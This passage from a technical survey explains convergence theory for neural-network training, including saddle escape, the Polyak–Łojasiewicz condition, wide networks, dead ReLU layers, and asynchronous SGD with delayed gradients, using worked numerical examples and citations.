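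Stronger results can be proved under further assumptions about the curvature at saddle points, the relation between the gradient and the loss, or the width of the network.

### Escaping saddles with noise

*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) calls a saddle strict if the loss curves downward in at least one direction. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has a strict saddle at a = b = 0. A second-order stationary point has zero gradient and no direction of downward curvature, so it cannot be a strict saddle, but it can be any local minimum, good or bad.

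A single strict saddle rarely delays gradient descent for long. Near the origin of (ab − 1)², with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a + b by about 1.2, so a run that starts with a + b at one millionth needs about 76 steps to bring it close to 1. If gradient descent from a random start converges at all, it converges to a second-order stationary point with probability one. But *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) shows that this can take exponentially long when a run passes one saddle after another. Each escape can leave the weights closer to the set of points from which gradient descent converges to the next saddle, which slows the next escape.

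Jin and colleagues add a small random push to every step. They show that the region near a saddle from which gradient descent would not escape in reasonable time must be very thin, because runs from two points that differ slightly along the direction in which the loss curves downward move apart exponentially fast, and at least one of them escapes. A random push is therefore unlikely to leave the weights inside that region. After an escape, the loss has fallen by about as much per step as it would have under a large gradient, up to logarithmic factors. The total number of steps therefore remains about LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/ε², times a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

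This result requires more assumptions than the basic guarantee. The second derivatives must change smoothly, which fails for a ReLU network wherever a neuron switches on or off, and extreme gradient noise must be rare. The gradient on each single example must also be smooth. Without that last condition, the noise part of the bound grows in proportion to the number of weights, so with a million weights, 10,000 steps become 10 billion. The added push matters because SGD's own noise may have no component in the direction that leads away from the saddle. The theorem guarantees that the run visits a suitable point at least once, so it again does not cover the final weights.

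For some problems, all local minima are global and all saddles are strict, so every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. Jin and colleagues list matrix completion, phase retrieval and tensor decomposition as examples, given suitable penalties and mild conditions. In their worked example, they approximate a matrix M by xxᵀ, where x is a vector. The stationary points are the origin and the suitably scaled eigenvectors of M. If the largest eigenvalue is unique, the loss curves downward towards its eigenvector from every other stationary point, so an algorithm that avoids strict saddles finds the best approximation.

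Deep networks do not fit this pattern, because even the deep linear networks that Kawaguchi studied can have non-strict saddles. These saddles may not affect a particular run, however. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) uses its classification of saddles to reinterpret an earlier convergence proof. Under that proof's assumptions, gradient descent from a standard random start never meets a non-strict saddle if the linear network is wide enough.

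Noise can also carry SGD out of a bad local minimum, but this may take a very long time. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) approximates SGD by a continuous random process. If the learning rate is small, the weights first gather around the nearest local minimum, which may be a poor one, and escape only later. The lower bound on the average escape time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, while the upper bound grows exponentially in that ratio. For a one-dimensional parabolic valley of radius 1, with all constants equal to 1 and one example per step, the bounds put the average escape between 100 and 440,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and between 10,000 and about 5 × 10⁴⁵ steps at 0.01. If the noise has constant strength in all directions, the escape time grows exponentially, by a classical result from physics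 called Kramers' law. The saddle theorems therefore don't imply that noise gets SGD out of bad minima in a reasonable time.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A different approach is to assume that a small gradient implies a small loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, in the form that Tyurin uses, requires some μ > 0 with

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*) for all x.

Every stationary point is then a global minimum, since a zero gradient leaves no room for a gap. Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition, but so does least squares with redundant features, where the minima form a flat valley. Substituting the condition into the one-step inequality gives

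E f(x_{t+1}) − f* ≤ (1 − ημ)(E f(x_t) − f*) + Lη²σ²/2.

The gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks geometrically until it reaches a noise floor of at most Lησ²/(2μ). This is almost the same guarantee as for strongly convex losses, but the proof does not require convexity.

The two-weight loss illustrates this for a network. Its squared gradient is 4(a² + b²)(ab − 1)², which is 4(a² + b²) times the loss. The PL condition therefore fails only because of the saddle at the origin. It holds in any region bounded away from that point, so the saddle does not affect a run that never approaches it.

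The PL condition only needs to hold near the starting weights, because it limits how far training travels. If the steps are very small and the lowest loss is zero, gradient descent moves a total distance of at most √(2f(x_0)/μ). If the condition holds within that distance of the start, gradient descent stays in that region and converges to a global minimum there. For a start at (1.2, 1.2), a radius of 0.32 is enough, and the minimum at (1, 1) is 0.28 away.

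Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, proved that sufficiently wide networks satisfy a condition of this kind in a ball around their random starting weights, and that the ball contains a global minimum. They also showed why convexity is the wrong property to look for. When a network has more weights than it needs to fit the data, its global minima typically form a curved surface. For example, the minima of (ab − 1)² lie on the hyperbola ab = 1, and the point halfway between any two of them, however close, is off the curve and has a positive loss. The loss is therefore not convex in any neighbourhood of a minimum, although the PL condition holds there.

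### Very wide networks

The PL constant of a network comes from how its predictions respond to its weights. Let r be the vector of errors on the n training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. For each pair of examples, take the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions with respect to the weights, and collect these numbers in an n-by-n matrix G. Then

‖∇f‖² = rᵀGr ≥ λ‖r‖² = 2λf,

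where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G. As long as λ stays above some positive number, the PL condition holds with that number as μ. Two identical inputs with different targets would make λ zero, and no network could fit them both.

In a wide network, G stays nearly constant during training. Suppose the output is the sum of m neurons divided by √m. If each neuron changes by about 1/√m, the output changes by about 1. A wider network can therefore fit the data with smaller changes to each weight, so G stays closer to its initial value.

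Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, used this argument to prove that gradient descent from a random start brings the training loss of a wide deep network to zero at a geometric rate. Their result covers squared error, exact gradients and smooth activation functions such as log(1 + exp(z)), a rounded version of ReLU. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, covered ReLU, both gradient descent and SGD, and both squared error and classification losses. They assume that all training inputs are at least some fixed distance apart. They describe the landscape near the starting weights as almost convex, which is compatible with Liu, Zhu and Belkin's result that greater width reduces the departure from convexity but does not remove it.

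The required widths are enormous. For H-layer residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, the proof by Du and colleagues requires about n⁴H² neurons per layer, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the data. Du and colleagues calculate that Allen-Zhu and colleagues need about n³⁰H³⁰, but caution that the different settings prevent a fair comparison. With 1,000 examples and 10 layers, these formulas give 10¹⁴ and 10¹²⁰ neurons per layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for direct practical use, and attribute most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of ReLU's kink.

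The theorems explain how bad local minima can exist without affecting training. The bad minima that Yun and colleagues describe also exist in wide networks, but training from random initial weights reaches a global minimum before the weights have moved far enough to get to a bad one. The NP-hardness results from the previous section concern networks with too few neurons to fit every dataset, so they do not apply to these wide networks.

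However, a network whose G stays constant behaves like a linear model with fixed features, known as its neural tangent kernel. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that a three-layer residual network provably learns functions that no such fixed-feature method can learn as efficiently, so this regime does not capture everything that networks do. The conclusion also covers only the training loss. It holds for random labels as well as real ones, so it cannot by itself explain why trained networks predict well on new data.

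### Networks that start dead

One theorem seems to suggest the opposite. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that when SGD, momentum methods or Adam train a fully connected network of any fixed size, the true risk (the expected error on new data from the same distribution) does not converge in probability to the lowest value the network could achieve. Adam is a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The theorem covers ReLU and other activation functions that are constant on some interval, and it holds for any choice of learning rates. It excludes only tasks in which the best prediction is the same for every input.

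The cause is a dead layer, in which every neuron outputs zero for every input. A ReLU neuron with weight w and bias c is dead for inputs z between −1 and 1 if c is below −|w|. When a whole layer is dead, the network predicts the same constant for every input. The gradients for that layer and all earlier ones are zero, so the optimiser never changes their weights and can only adjust the constant. For the target |z|, with z spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best constant is 1/2, and the mean squared error never falls below 1/12.

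If w and c come from independent standard normal distributions, one such neuron is dead at the start with probability 1/4. The probability that every neuron in a single hidden layer is dead at the start is 1/16 for two neurons, about one in a million for ten, and about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for a hundred. The general theorem of Do and colleagues shows only that the probability of failure is above zero, but this rules out convergence in probability because no amount of further training reduces it.

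They also prove that failure becomes almost certain if depth grows fast enough relative to width. After the first hidden layer, a ReLU layer receives no negative inputs, so it is dead whenever all its weights and biases are negative. This happens with probability 1/64 in a layer of width 2, so a stack of 100 such layers has at least a 79% chance of containing a dead one. At width 10, the same argument requires about 10³³ layers to show that failure is likely. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which would carry the signal past a dead layer.

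A dead network is consistent with the other results. Once its output has settled at the best constant, its gradient is zero, which the stationary-point guarantee allows. Small changes to the weights leave the dead layer dead, so the loss has no direction of downward curvature and the point is not a strict saddle. The smooth activation functions in Du and colleagues' theorem are never constant on an interval, so neurons that use them cannot die in this sense. Allen-Zhu and colleagues do use ReLU, but their guarantee holds with high probability over the random start. Greater width makes a dead layer rarer, and they choose a width large enough to make failure unlikely. Do and colleagues instead fix the width and ask whether longer training can eliminate failure.

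But greater width does not always help. Do and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a ReLU network's probability of missing the optimum tends to one as its width grows, provided that no network of the given size can represent the target exactly. A wide layer will almost certainly contain at least one dead neuron. With 100 neurons and the same starting distribution, the chance that none is dead is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If every extra neuron would allow a slightly better fit, losing even one puts the exact optimum out of reach, although the loss may still be very close to optimal. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' setting, the network has far more neurons than it needs to fit the training examples exactly, so it can lose some and still reach zero training loss.

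## What does a delayed gradient do when the loss is convex?

Delay can make gradient descent diverge even on the simplest convex loss. Take the one-weight loss f(x) = (a/2)x², which has curvature a and gradient ax. If every gradient arrives τ updates late, the update is

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa·x(t−τ).

Start at x = 1 with η = 1/a, the learning rate that reaches the minimum in one step without delay. With τ = 2, the weight waits at 1 for the first gradient to arrive and then takes the values

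1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7, …

At step 3 the weight is at the minimum, but two gradients computed at x = 1 have yet to arrive, and each pushes the weight down by another 1. The first gradient that pushes it back up is computed at x = −1 and takes effect only at step 7. The swings keep growing, reaching −2, then 4, then −7, then 14.

Halving the learning rate fixes this. With ηa = 0.5 and the same delay, the weight overshoots to −0.75, swings back to 0.56 and gradually settles at zero.

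### The largest safe learning rate

To find where the swings stop shrinking and start growing, look for solutions of the form x(t) = z^t. Substituting this into the update gives the characteristic equation

z^(τ+1) − z^τ + ηa = 0.

It has τ + 1 roots, most of them complex numbers, and x(t) is a combination of their powers. The weight converges to zero from every starting point only if all the roots have magnitude below 1.

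For a tiny learning rate, one root is close to 1 − ηa and the others are close to zero, so the method is stable. The roots move continuously as η grows, and stability ends when one of them first reaches magnitude 1. Write that root as z = e^(iθ) and rearrange the equation as

z^τ(1 − z) = ηa.

The left side has magnitude 2 sin(θ/2) and angle τθ + θ/2 − π/2. The right side is a positive real number, so the angle must be zero, up to full turns. The smallest solution is θ = π/(2τ + 1), which gives the limit

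ηa = 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)).

Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived this formula to study which minima a network can reach under delay.

| Delay τ | Limit on ηa | Share of the limit without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.618 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.149 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.0156 | 0.8% |

For all but the shortest delays, the limit is close to π/(2τ + 1), so the largest safe learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/τ. At the limit, the weight completes one oscillation every 4τ + 2 steps, or 42 steps for a delay of 10. Giladi and colleagues found numerically that the same inverse relation holds when the delay varies at random, with the average delay in place of τ.

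They also found that momentum makes delay more harmful. In their version, momentum replaces each gradient with a running average of past gradients. When that average gives weight 0.9 to its previous value, the limit on ηa rises from 2 to 38 without delay, but falls from 0.149 to about 0.114 with a delay of 10.

A quadratic loss with many weights splits into independent one-weight problems, one along each eigenvector of its matrix of second derivatives. The largest curvature L limits the learning rate for all of them, so progress is slowest along the flattest directions. If L = 1, gradient descent without delay can cover up to 2% of the remaining distance per step along a direction with curvature 0.01. With a delay of 10 steps, it can cover only about 0.15%.

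### Delay without noise

Convexity does not prevent this divergence, since the example is convex. The convex theorems avoid it by choosing a learning rate that allows for the delay. For convex quadratics with exact gradients and a constant delay, Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018), in *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, proved that

f(x_T) − f* ≤ 17LR²(τ + 1)/(T + 1)

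when η = 1/(20L(τ + 1)) and T is at least (τ + 1) ln(2(τ + 1)), which is 34 steps for a delay of 10. Apart from the constant, this is the bound for ordinary gradient descent multiplied by τ + 1. So the method still reaches the lowest loss, but a delay of 10 multiplies the number of steps by 11. The constant is pessimistic: for that delay, the theorem's learning rate is about 33 times smaller than the stability limit.

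The proof uses the same characteristic equation. At this learning rate, one root is real and at most 1 − ηa. The others have magnitude at most 1 − 3/(2(τ + 1)), so their contribution soon becomes negligible. From then on, the error along a direction with curvature a is at most 3(1 − ηa)^(T+1) times its initial value. Convexity ensures that a is never negative. If the loss curved downward in some direction, a would be negative, one root would exceed 1, and the weights would move away from the stationary point.

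A slowdown by a factor of τ + 1 is no better than waiting for each gradient to arrive before taking the next step. Arjevani and colleagues proved that no method that builds its steps from the gradients it has received can avoid a slowdown proportional to the delay in the worst case. For any such method, there are convex quadratics with enough weights on which the error after T steps is at least L(τ + 1)²R²/(45T²). An accelerated method that waits for each gradient matches this bound up to constant factors. So when the gradients are exact, using stale gradients instead of waiting improves the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

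### Why noise makes delay cheap

Noise changes the picture. For the same quadratics with gradient noise σ², Arjevani and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed for an error of ε is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

σ²R²/ε² + τLR²/ε.

In the earlier example, where L = σ² = 1, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, noise alone accounts for a million steps and each unit of delay adds 10,000. A delay of 10 therefore adds about 10%, and a delay of 100 doubles the total.

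Noise already requires a small learning rate. SGD needed a rate of 0.0025 to reach this accuracy without delay, and the stability limit stays above 0.0025 until the delay exceeds 600. With steps that small, the weights barely move during a delay of τ updates, so a stale gradient is still nearly correct.

This depends on the loss being smooth. An early paper, *Distributed asynchronous incremental subgradient methods* (Nedić, Bertsekas and Borkar, 2001), analyzes a coordinator that steps along whichever gradients its processors have ready, for convex losses that can have corners, such as |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. For these losses the error is of order √(τ/T), so a delay of 10 multiplies the number of steps needed to reach a given error by 10, however long the run. Near a corner, a delayed gradient can have the wrong sign even if the weights have hardly moved. On |x|, the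 weight crosses zero without slowing down and keeps going for another τ steps.

Agarwal and Duchi (2011), in *Distributed Delayed Stochastic Optimization*, showed that smoothness removes this lasting penalty. They assume that the loss on each example is convex, that the expected squared gradient is at most G², and that the search stays within a bounded region of size about R. For a constant delay and a suitable learning rate, the expected error is of order

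σR/√T + (LR² + τGR)/T + LG²τ²R²/(σ²T),

ignoring a logarithm. Only σR/√T matters in the long run, and it does not contain τ. The delay may also vary at random, provided that its mean square is bounded.

The proof starts from the tangent inequality, which for a convex loss with a minimum at x* gives

f(x_t) − f* ≤ ∇f(x_t)·(x_t − x*).

Using a stale gradient instead of the current one introduces the error

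(∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x_{t−τ}))·(x_{t+1} − x*).

The obvious bound on this error is proportional to the distance that the weights travel in τ updates. With a learning rate of order 1/√T, that would add an error of order τ/√T, which never becomes negligible next to the noise. Agarwal and Duchi obtain a better bound from the height of the loss at x above its tangent at y:

D(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − ∇f(y)·(x − y).

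The error caused by the delay is exactly

D(x*, x_t) − D(x*, x_{t−τ}) − D(x_{t+1}, x_t) + D(x_{t+1}, x_{t−τ}).

Summing this over the whole run cancels the heights at x*, except for a few at the two ends. A convex loss never lies below its tangents, so D(x_{t+1}, x_t) cannot be negative, and dropping it only weakens the bound. The remaining term is D(x_{t+1}, x_{t−τ}), which smoothness limits to L/2 times the squared distance between x_{t−τ} and x_{t+1}. The resulting error is of order τ²/T instead of τ/√T.

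The last step of the proof needs convexity again, because the theorem applies to the average of the weights over training, and a convex loss at that average is no higher than the average of the losses. Convexity also makes it convenient to drop D(x_{t+1}, x_t), but smoothness would keep that term small even without convexity. The tangent inequality is essential, because on a non-convex loss, moving against the gradient may take the weights further from the best minimum.

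Agarwal and Duchi's theory also covers n workers that take turns sending gradients, each averaged over about n examples. In the long run, the workers reach a given error n times sooner than one machine. But ignoring constants, the basic bound guarantees this full speedup only after about n⁷ updates, which is 10 million for 10 workers and 10¹⁴ for 100. When Agarwal and Duchi simulated this scheme for logistic regression on about 800,000 Reuters news articles, the speedup was nearly proportional to the number of workers up to about 15, and then levelled off.

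Arjevani and colleagues' result for quadratics allows much longer delays. In Agarwal and Duchi's bound, delay becomes negligible only if τ is well below T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million updates. For quadratics, τ need only be well below √T, or 1,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the quadratic is also strongly convex, the delay can be nearly as long as the run.

### Hogwild! and sparse updates

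In these models, a server applies one complete gradient at a time. This can be slow when several processors share one computer's memory, because a processor that locks the weights during its update makes the others wait. *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) removed the locks. Each processor picks a random example, reads the weights it needs, computes a gradient and adds the result to the shared weights one number at a time, while the other processors do the same. A processor may therefore read weights that include only part of another's update.

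This works best when each example involves only a few weights. For instance, a linear classifier for news articles has one weight per word, and an article's gradient changes only the weights of the words it contains, so two processors working on different articles rarely interfere with each other.

The theorem assumes that the error on each example is convex, that the total loss is smooth and strongly convex, that gradients are bounded, and that no gradient is more than τ updates old. It analyses a simplified version that updates one randomly chosen weight per gradient. Compared with a single processor, the bound on the number of updates grows by a factor of

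1 + 6τρ + 6τ²Ω√Δ.

Here Ω is the largest number of weights that any example uses, Δ is the largest fraction of examples that use any one weight, and ρ is the largest fraction that overlap with any one example. Strong convexity steadily pulls the weights towards the single minimum. Stale and overlapping updates weaken that pull, which the proof represents as lower curvature.

Suppose each example uses at most 10 weights and no weight appears in more than one example in a million. The factor is then 1.24 for a delay of 2 and about 7 for a delay of 10. Since the delay grows with the number of processors, adding more soon brings no further guaranteed gain. For a model with a million weights in which every example uses every weight, a delay of 10 makes the factor about 600 million. Most deep networks are closer to this dense case, because a single example usually changes weights throughout the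 network.

Hogwild! did much better in practice than the theorem suggests. In the Reuters data, at least one word feature appears in every article (Δ = 1), yet ten processors trained a linear classifier about three times as fast as one. Hogwild! took 9.5 seconds, while a scheme in which the processors update in a fixed order took 61.8 seconds and reached the same error. For film ratings from Netflix, the times were 301 and 2,569 seconds. The ratings model multiplies weights for users by weights for films, as in the loss (ab − 1)², so it is not convex and the theorem does not apply. The advantage over the fixed-order scheme depends on gradients being quick to compute. When Niu and colleagues slowed each gradient to more than a millisecond, the two schemes were equally fast.

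### When some gradients are much later than others

Delays in a real cluster aren't constant, and a few gradients may arrive extremely late. In *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching*, Attia, Gaash and Koren (2024) credit Stich and Karimireddy (2020) with extending the fixed-delay result from quadratics to general smooth losses. Attia and colleagues also prove that, with a constant learning rate, the guarantee for plain asynchronous SGD must depend on the longest delay. One worker that stalls for an hour could therefore force the whole run to use a tiny learning rate.

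Attia and colleagues avoid this by collecting gradients into batches and discarding those that are too old. Let τ_q be a delay that a share q of the gradients does not exceed. For smooth convex losses, leaving out L and R, their error is of order

(1 + τ_q²)/(qT)² + σ/√(qT).

If nine gradients in ten have a delay of 5 and the tenth has a delay of 1,000, the average delay is about 105. Choosing q = 0.9 replaces that average with 5 but loses a tenth of the gradients. The part that depends on delay now falls as 1/T², because the batches allow an accelerated method. For a constant delay, this matches the form of Arjevani and colleagues' lower bound. A second version of the algorithm finds the best q without knowing the delays in advance.

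### The early phase

The effect of a delay depends on how long training lasts. For convex quadratics, the error bound of Arjevani and colleagues is the sum of a noise term, Rσ/√T, and a term proportional to the delay. The table lists both terms for R = 10 and L = σ² = 1, omitting constants and logarithms, with the learning rate tuned to the length of the run.

| Updates | Noise part | Other part, no delay | Other part, delay of 100 |
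|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

After 10,000 updates, delay accounts for most of the error bound. After 100 million, the delay term is only a tenth the size of the noise term. Both terms continue to fall towards zero, so the method still approaches the lowest loss. The delay mainly lengthens the early phase, before noise becomes the main source of error. If the loss is strongly convex, that phase lasts only about τL/μ updates, up to logarithmic factors.

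On a convex loss, a small enough step against a stale gradient, taken from the point where the worker computed it, would have brought the weights closer to every global minimum. On a non-convex loss, gradients computed at different points can lead toward different minima, and a worker may compute a gradient in one valley and deliver it after the weights have moved to another.

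## What is proved about asynchronous SGD when the loss is not convex?

Under suitable conditions, asynchronous SGD on a non-convex loss reaches weights where the gradient is small. If the delays are moderate, it needs about as many updates as SGD on one machine. The proofs bound how far the weights can move while a worker computes a gradient, so most gradients are still nearly correct when they arrive. They do not establish which valley of the loss the weights end up in.

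### Convergence without a rate

Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986) proved an early theorem about asynchronous SGD for smooth losses that may have several local minima. In their model, each processor updates its own copy of the weights and occasionally mixes in copies from other processors. The theorem assumes that every update points downhill on average and that every message arrives within a fixed time.

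What is proved depends on the noise in the gradients. If the gradients are exact, or the noise shrinks along with the gradient, then a small enough constant learning rate makes the gradient converge to zero at every processor. Ordinary SGD noise persists even at a minimum, so the learning rate has to shrink like 1/n after n updates, and the result is weaker. The loss still converges, and the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, but the theorem does not rule out growth in between. The shrinking steps do let the processors communicate less and less often.

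Both results about the gradient also require that the weights with a loss below any given level form a bounded set. The two-weight loss (ab − 1)² does not meet this requirement, because it is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, which is unbounded. Adding weight decay would make these sets bounded.

The proof follows the weights that all processors would eventually agree on if they stopped computing and only exchanged messages. Each processor's copy differs from these common weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate and to the limits on delay. With small steps, a gradient computed at any copy is nearly correct for the common weights, so they move almost as they would under ordinary descent. The 1984 version of the paper, *Distributed Asynchronous Deterministic and Stochastic Gradient Optimization Algorithms*, conjectured that with shrinking learning rates, delay would worsen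 only the early phase, not the rate of convergence.

### A rate for bounded delays

Lian, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Asynchronous Parallel Stochastic Gradient for Nonconvex Optimization*, proved a result very close to that conjecture, though for a constant learning rate. They assume an L-smooth loss, independent samples, gradients that are correct on average where the worker computed them, noise of at most σ², and no delay above τ_max. With one gradient per update and a suitable learning rate, the average squared gradient over T updates is at most

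4σ√(LΔ/T), provided that T ≥ 4LΔ(τ_max + 1)²/σ².

The delay appears only in the condition on T. With L = Δ = σ² = 1 and a target of ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 160,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.0025 for any maximum delay from 0 to 199. The single-machine proof required 80,000, so allowing these delays at most doubles the number of updates.

Lian and colleagues also improved on Agarwal and Duchi's result for convex losses by showing that the delay can grow like √T, instead of T^(1/4), before it affects the rate. However, Lian and colleagues' guarantee bounds only the gradient, whereas Agarwal and Duchi's bounds the loss itself. Lian and colleagues obtained a similar rate for processors that share memory without locks, as in Hogwild!, again without assuming convexity.

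Cohen, Daniely and colleagues (2021), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization Robust to Arbitrary Delays*, credit Stich and Karimireddy (2020) with a sharper form of the bound, which separates the cost of noise from the cost of delay. With L = Δ = 1 and constants left out, the number of updates is

σ²/ε² + τ_max/ε.

For σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100τ_max. A maximum delay of 10 therefore adds 10% to the first term, and the two terms are equal at a delay of 100. Up to about that point, noise slows convergence more than the delay does, for the same reason as with convex losses.

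In general the crossover comes at a delay of about σ²/ε. A stricter target raises the crossover because the run is longer and uses smaller steps. Larger batches lower it. If each worker averages 100 examples, σ² falls to 0.01 and the crossover falls from a delay of 100 to a delay of 1. The run still needs fewer updates than before, but almost any delay lengthens it.

### A second set of weights

The single-machine proof requires gradients that are correct on average at the current weights, but a delayed gradient is correct on average at the older weights where it was computed. In *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues (2022) handle this by introducing a second, virtual set of weights that exists only in the proof.

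Suppose that n workers draw from the same data and are always busy. The real weights x_t change when a gradient arrives. The virtual weights v_t change as soon as a worker starts on a gradient, as if it had finished at once:

v_{t+1} = v_t − ηg(x_t).

The two sets of weights then differ only by the gradients that the workers have started but not yet delivered. Take the earlier example in which workers A, B and C need 2, 5 and 9 seconds. At second 6, A delivers a gradient, which produces x_4, and A starts again from there. C is still working on a gradient at x_0 and B on one at x_3, so

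x_4 − v_4 = η[g(x_0) + g(x_3)].

If worker C took an hour instead of nine seconds, it would still account for only one missing gradient. Earlier proofs bounded this distance in terms of the delays, but with n workers it is always a sum of n − 1 gradients.

Now apply smoothness to the virtual weights. The noise in g(x_t) is fresh, so on average v moves against ∇f(x_t). That differs from the gradient at v_t by at most L times the distance between x_t and v_t. For η ≤ 1/(2L), the result is

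E f(v_{t+1}) ≤ E f(v_t) − (η/4) E‖∇f(x_t)‖² + (ηL²/2) E‖x_t − v_t‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

Apart from its constants, this is the single-machine inequality with one extra term for the distance. The argument uses only how far the loss has fallen. It doesn't need a tangent inequality or the distance to a best minimum, which is where the convex proof failed.

It remains to bound the distance. Since x_t − v_t is η times a sum of n − 1 noisy gradients,

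E‖x_t − v_t‖² ≤ 2η²(n − 1)[σ² + Σ E‖∇f(x_s)‖²],

where the sum runs over the points x_s at which the other workers are still computing. Add this up over the run. A gradient with delay τ_s is unfinished during τ_s updates, so it enters the total τ_s times. If no delay exceeds τ_max, a learning rate of at most 1/(L√(8nτ_max)) keeps this part below half of the decrease that the gradients produce. What is left has the same form as on one machine, a term in Δ/(ηT) plus a term in Lησ². Apart from a correction at the start, when all n workers read x_0, that completes the proof.

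The number of updates it gives, for L = Δ = 1 and up to constants, is

σ²/ε² + √(nτ_max)/ε.

Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, proved this rate for plain asynchronous SGD with a constant learning rate. They also noticed that the average delay with n workers is n − 1, and that slow workers change only how the delay is distributed. Each update makes the other n − 1 unfinished gradients one update older, so T updates add a total delay of (n − 1)T. In the example, the six gradients delivered in nine seconds have delays that add up to 8, and the two unfinished ones are already 3 and 1 updates old, which gives a total of 12, or 2 × 6.

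### One very slow worker

Suppose nine workers need one second per gradient and a tenth worker needs 1,000 seconds. While the slow worker computes one gradient, the others make 9,000 updates, so the largest delay is 9,000. The average delay is 9. The table compares the bounds for σ² = L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, omitting constant factors.

| Delay that enters the bound | Its value | Updates |
|---|---|---|
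| Largest | 9,000 | 910,000 |
| Square root of average times largest | 285 | 38,500 |
| Average | 9 | 10,900 |

By the first bound, switching off the slow worker would cut the number of updates from 910,000 to 10,800, although that worker supplies only one gradient in 9,001. This is an artefact of the analysis, because such rare gradients cannot slow training that much if the steps are small. Koloskova and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a worker returns its only gradient at the end of training. The largest delay then equals the length of the run, so the first bound never falls below a constant, however long the run is.

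Cohen and colleagues were the first to obtain the result in the bottom row for non-convex losses, by changing the algorithm. In their method, Picky SGD, a worker returns its gradient along with the weights it used to compute it. The server uses the gradient only if those weights lie within √ε/(2L) of the current ones (0.05 in the example). Because the loss is smooth, the old gradient is then close to the current one, however many updates have passed.

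This rule cannot reject every gradient for long. At least half of the gradients have a delay of no more than twice the average. If the server has rejected everything for longer than that, the weights have not changed, so the next gradient with a delay in that range was computed at the current weights and is accepted. For L = Δ = 1, Cohen and colleagues prove that 500(σ²/ε² + (τ_avg + 1)/ε) updates, where τ_avg is the average delay, are enough for some point of the run to have a squared gradient of at most ε with probability at least one half. In the example, this is 5.5 million updates. Independent restarts raise the probability. Koloskova and colleagues point out that returning the old weights doubles the communication and that the distance threshold must also be tuned.

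Koloskova et al. and Mishchenko et al. independently found a simpler remedy, making the learning rate depend on the delay. In Koloskova et al.'s version, the server applies the usual rate to gradients with a delay of up to 2n and a rate below 1/(4Lτ) to those with longer delays. The slow worker in the example, with a delay of 9,000, gets a rate below 0.00003. The server can also drop these late gradients by setting their rate to zero. At most half of all gradients have a delay of more than twice the average, so dropping them wastes at most half the work, and the largest delay among the rest is 2n.

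The virtual weights show why shrinking a delayed gradient's learning rate works as well as dropping the gradient. A gradient with learning rate η_s and delay τ_s adds η_s²τ_s to the total distance, and keeping η_s at or below 1/(4Lτ_s) limits this to η_s/(4L), whatever the delay. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* uses this bound in an appendix lemma to limit the error from delayed gradients to one eighth of the sum of learning rates times squared gradients. The virtual weights use a learning rate that depends on a delay not yet known, but this isn't a problem because the algorithm never computes them.

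The resulting number of updates is of order

σ²/ε² + n/ε.

The guarantee holds for any pattern of delays, and the server does not need to know them in advance. As on a single machine, it applies to the weights at a randomly chosen step of the run, not to the final weights. Here, the probability of choosing each step is proportional to its learning rate.

No proof that covers all schedules can improve on this rate. Synchronous training is a special case of Koloskova and colleagues' algorithm in which the server gives all n workers the same weights, applies their gradients one at a time, and hands out new weights only when all have finished. The lower bound by Arjevani, Foster and colleagues implies that such training needs on the order of σ²/ε² + n/ε gradients in the worst case. These figures count updates and don't measure running time.

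### When slow gradients are different

For delay-dependent learning rates, Mishchenko and colleagues assume that the delays are independent of the data, and note that this can fail when inputs vary in length. If long documents take longer to process, their gradients arrive later, and a server that shrinks or drops late gradients then gives those documents too little weight in training.

The same thing happens when workers hold different data, such as phones that keep their owners' messages private. Suppose one worker's loss is (x − 1)²/2 and another's is (x + 1)²/2, so their average is lowest at x = 0. If the first worker is nine times as fast, asynchronous SGD with small steps settles near x = 0.8, where nine of the first worker's updates cancel one of the second's. The gradient of the average loss there is 0.8, and more training does not reduce it.

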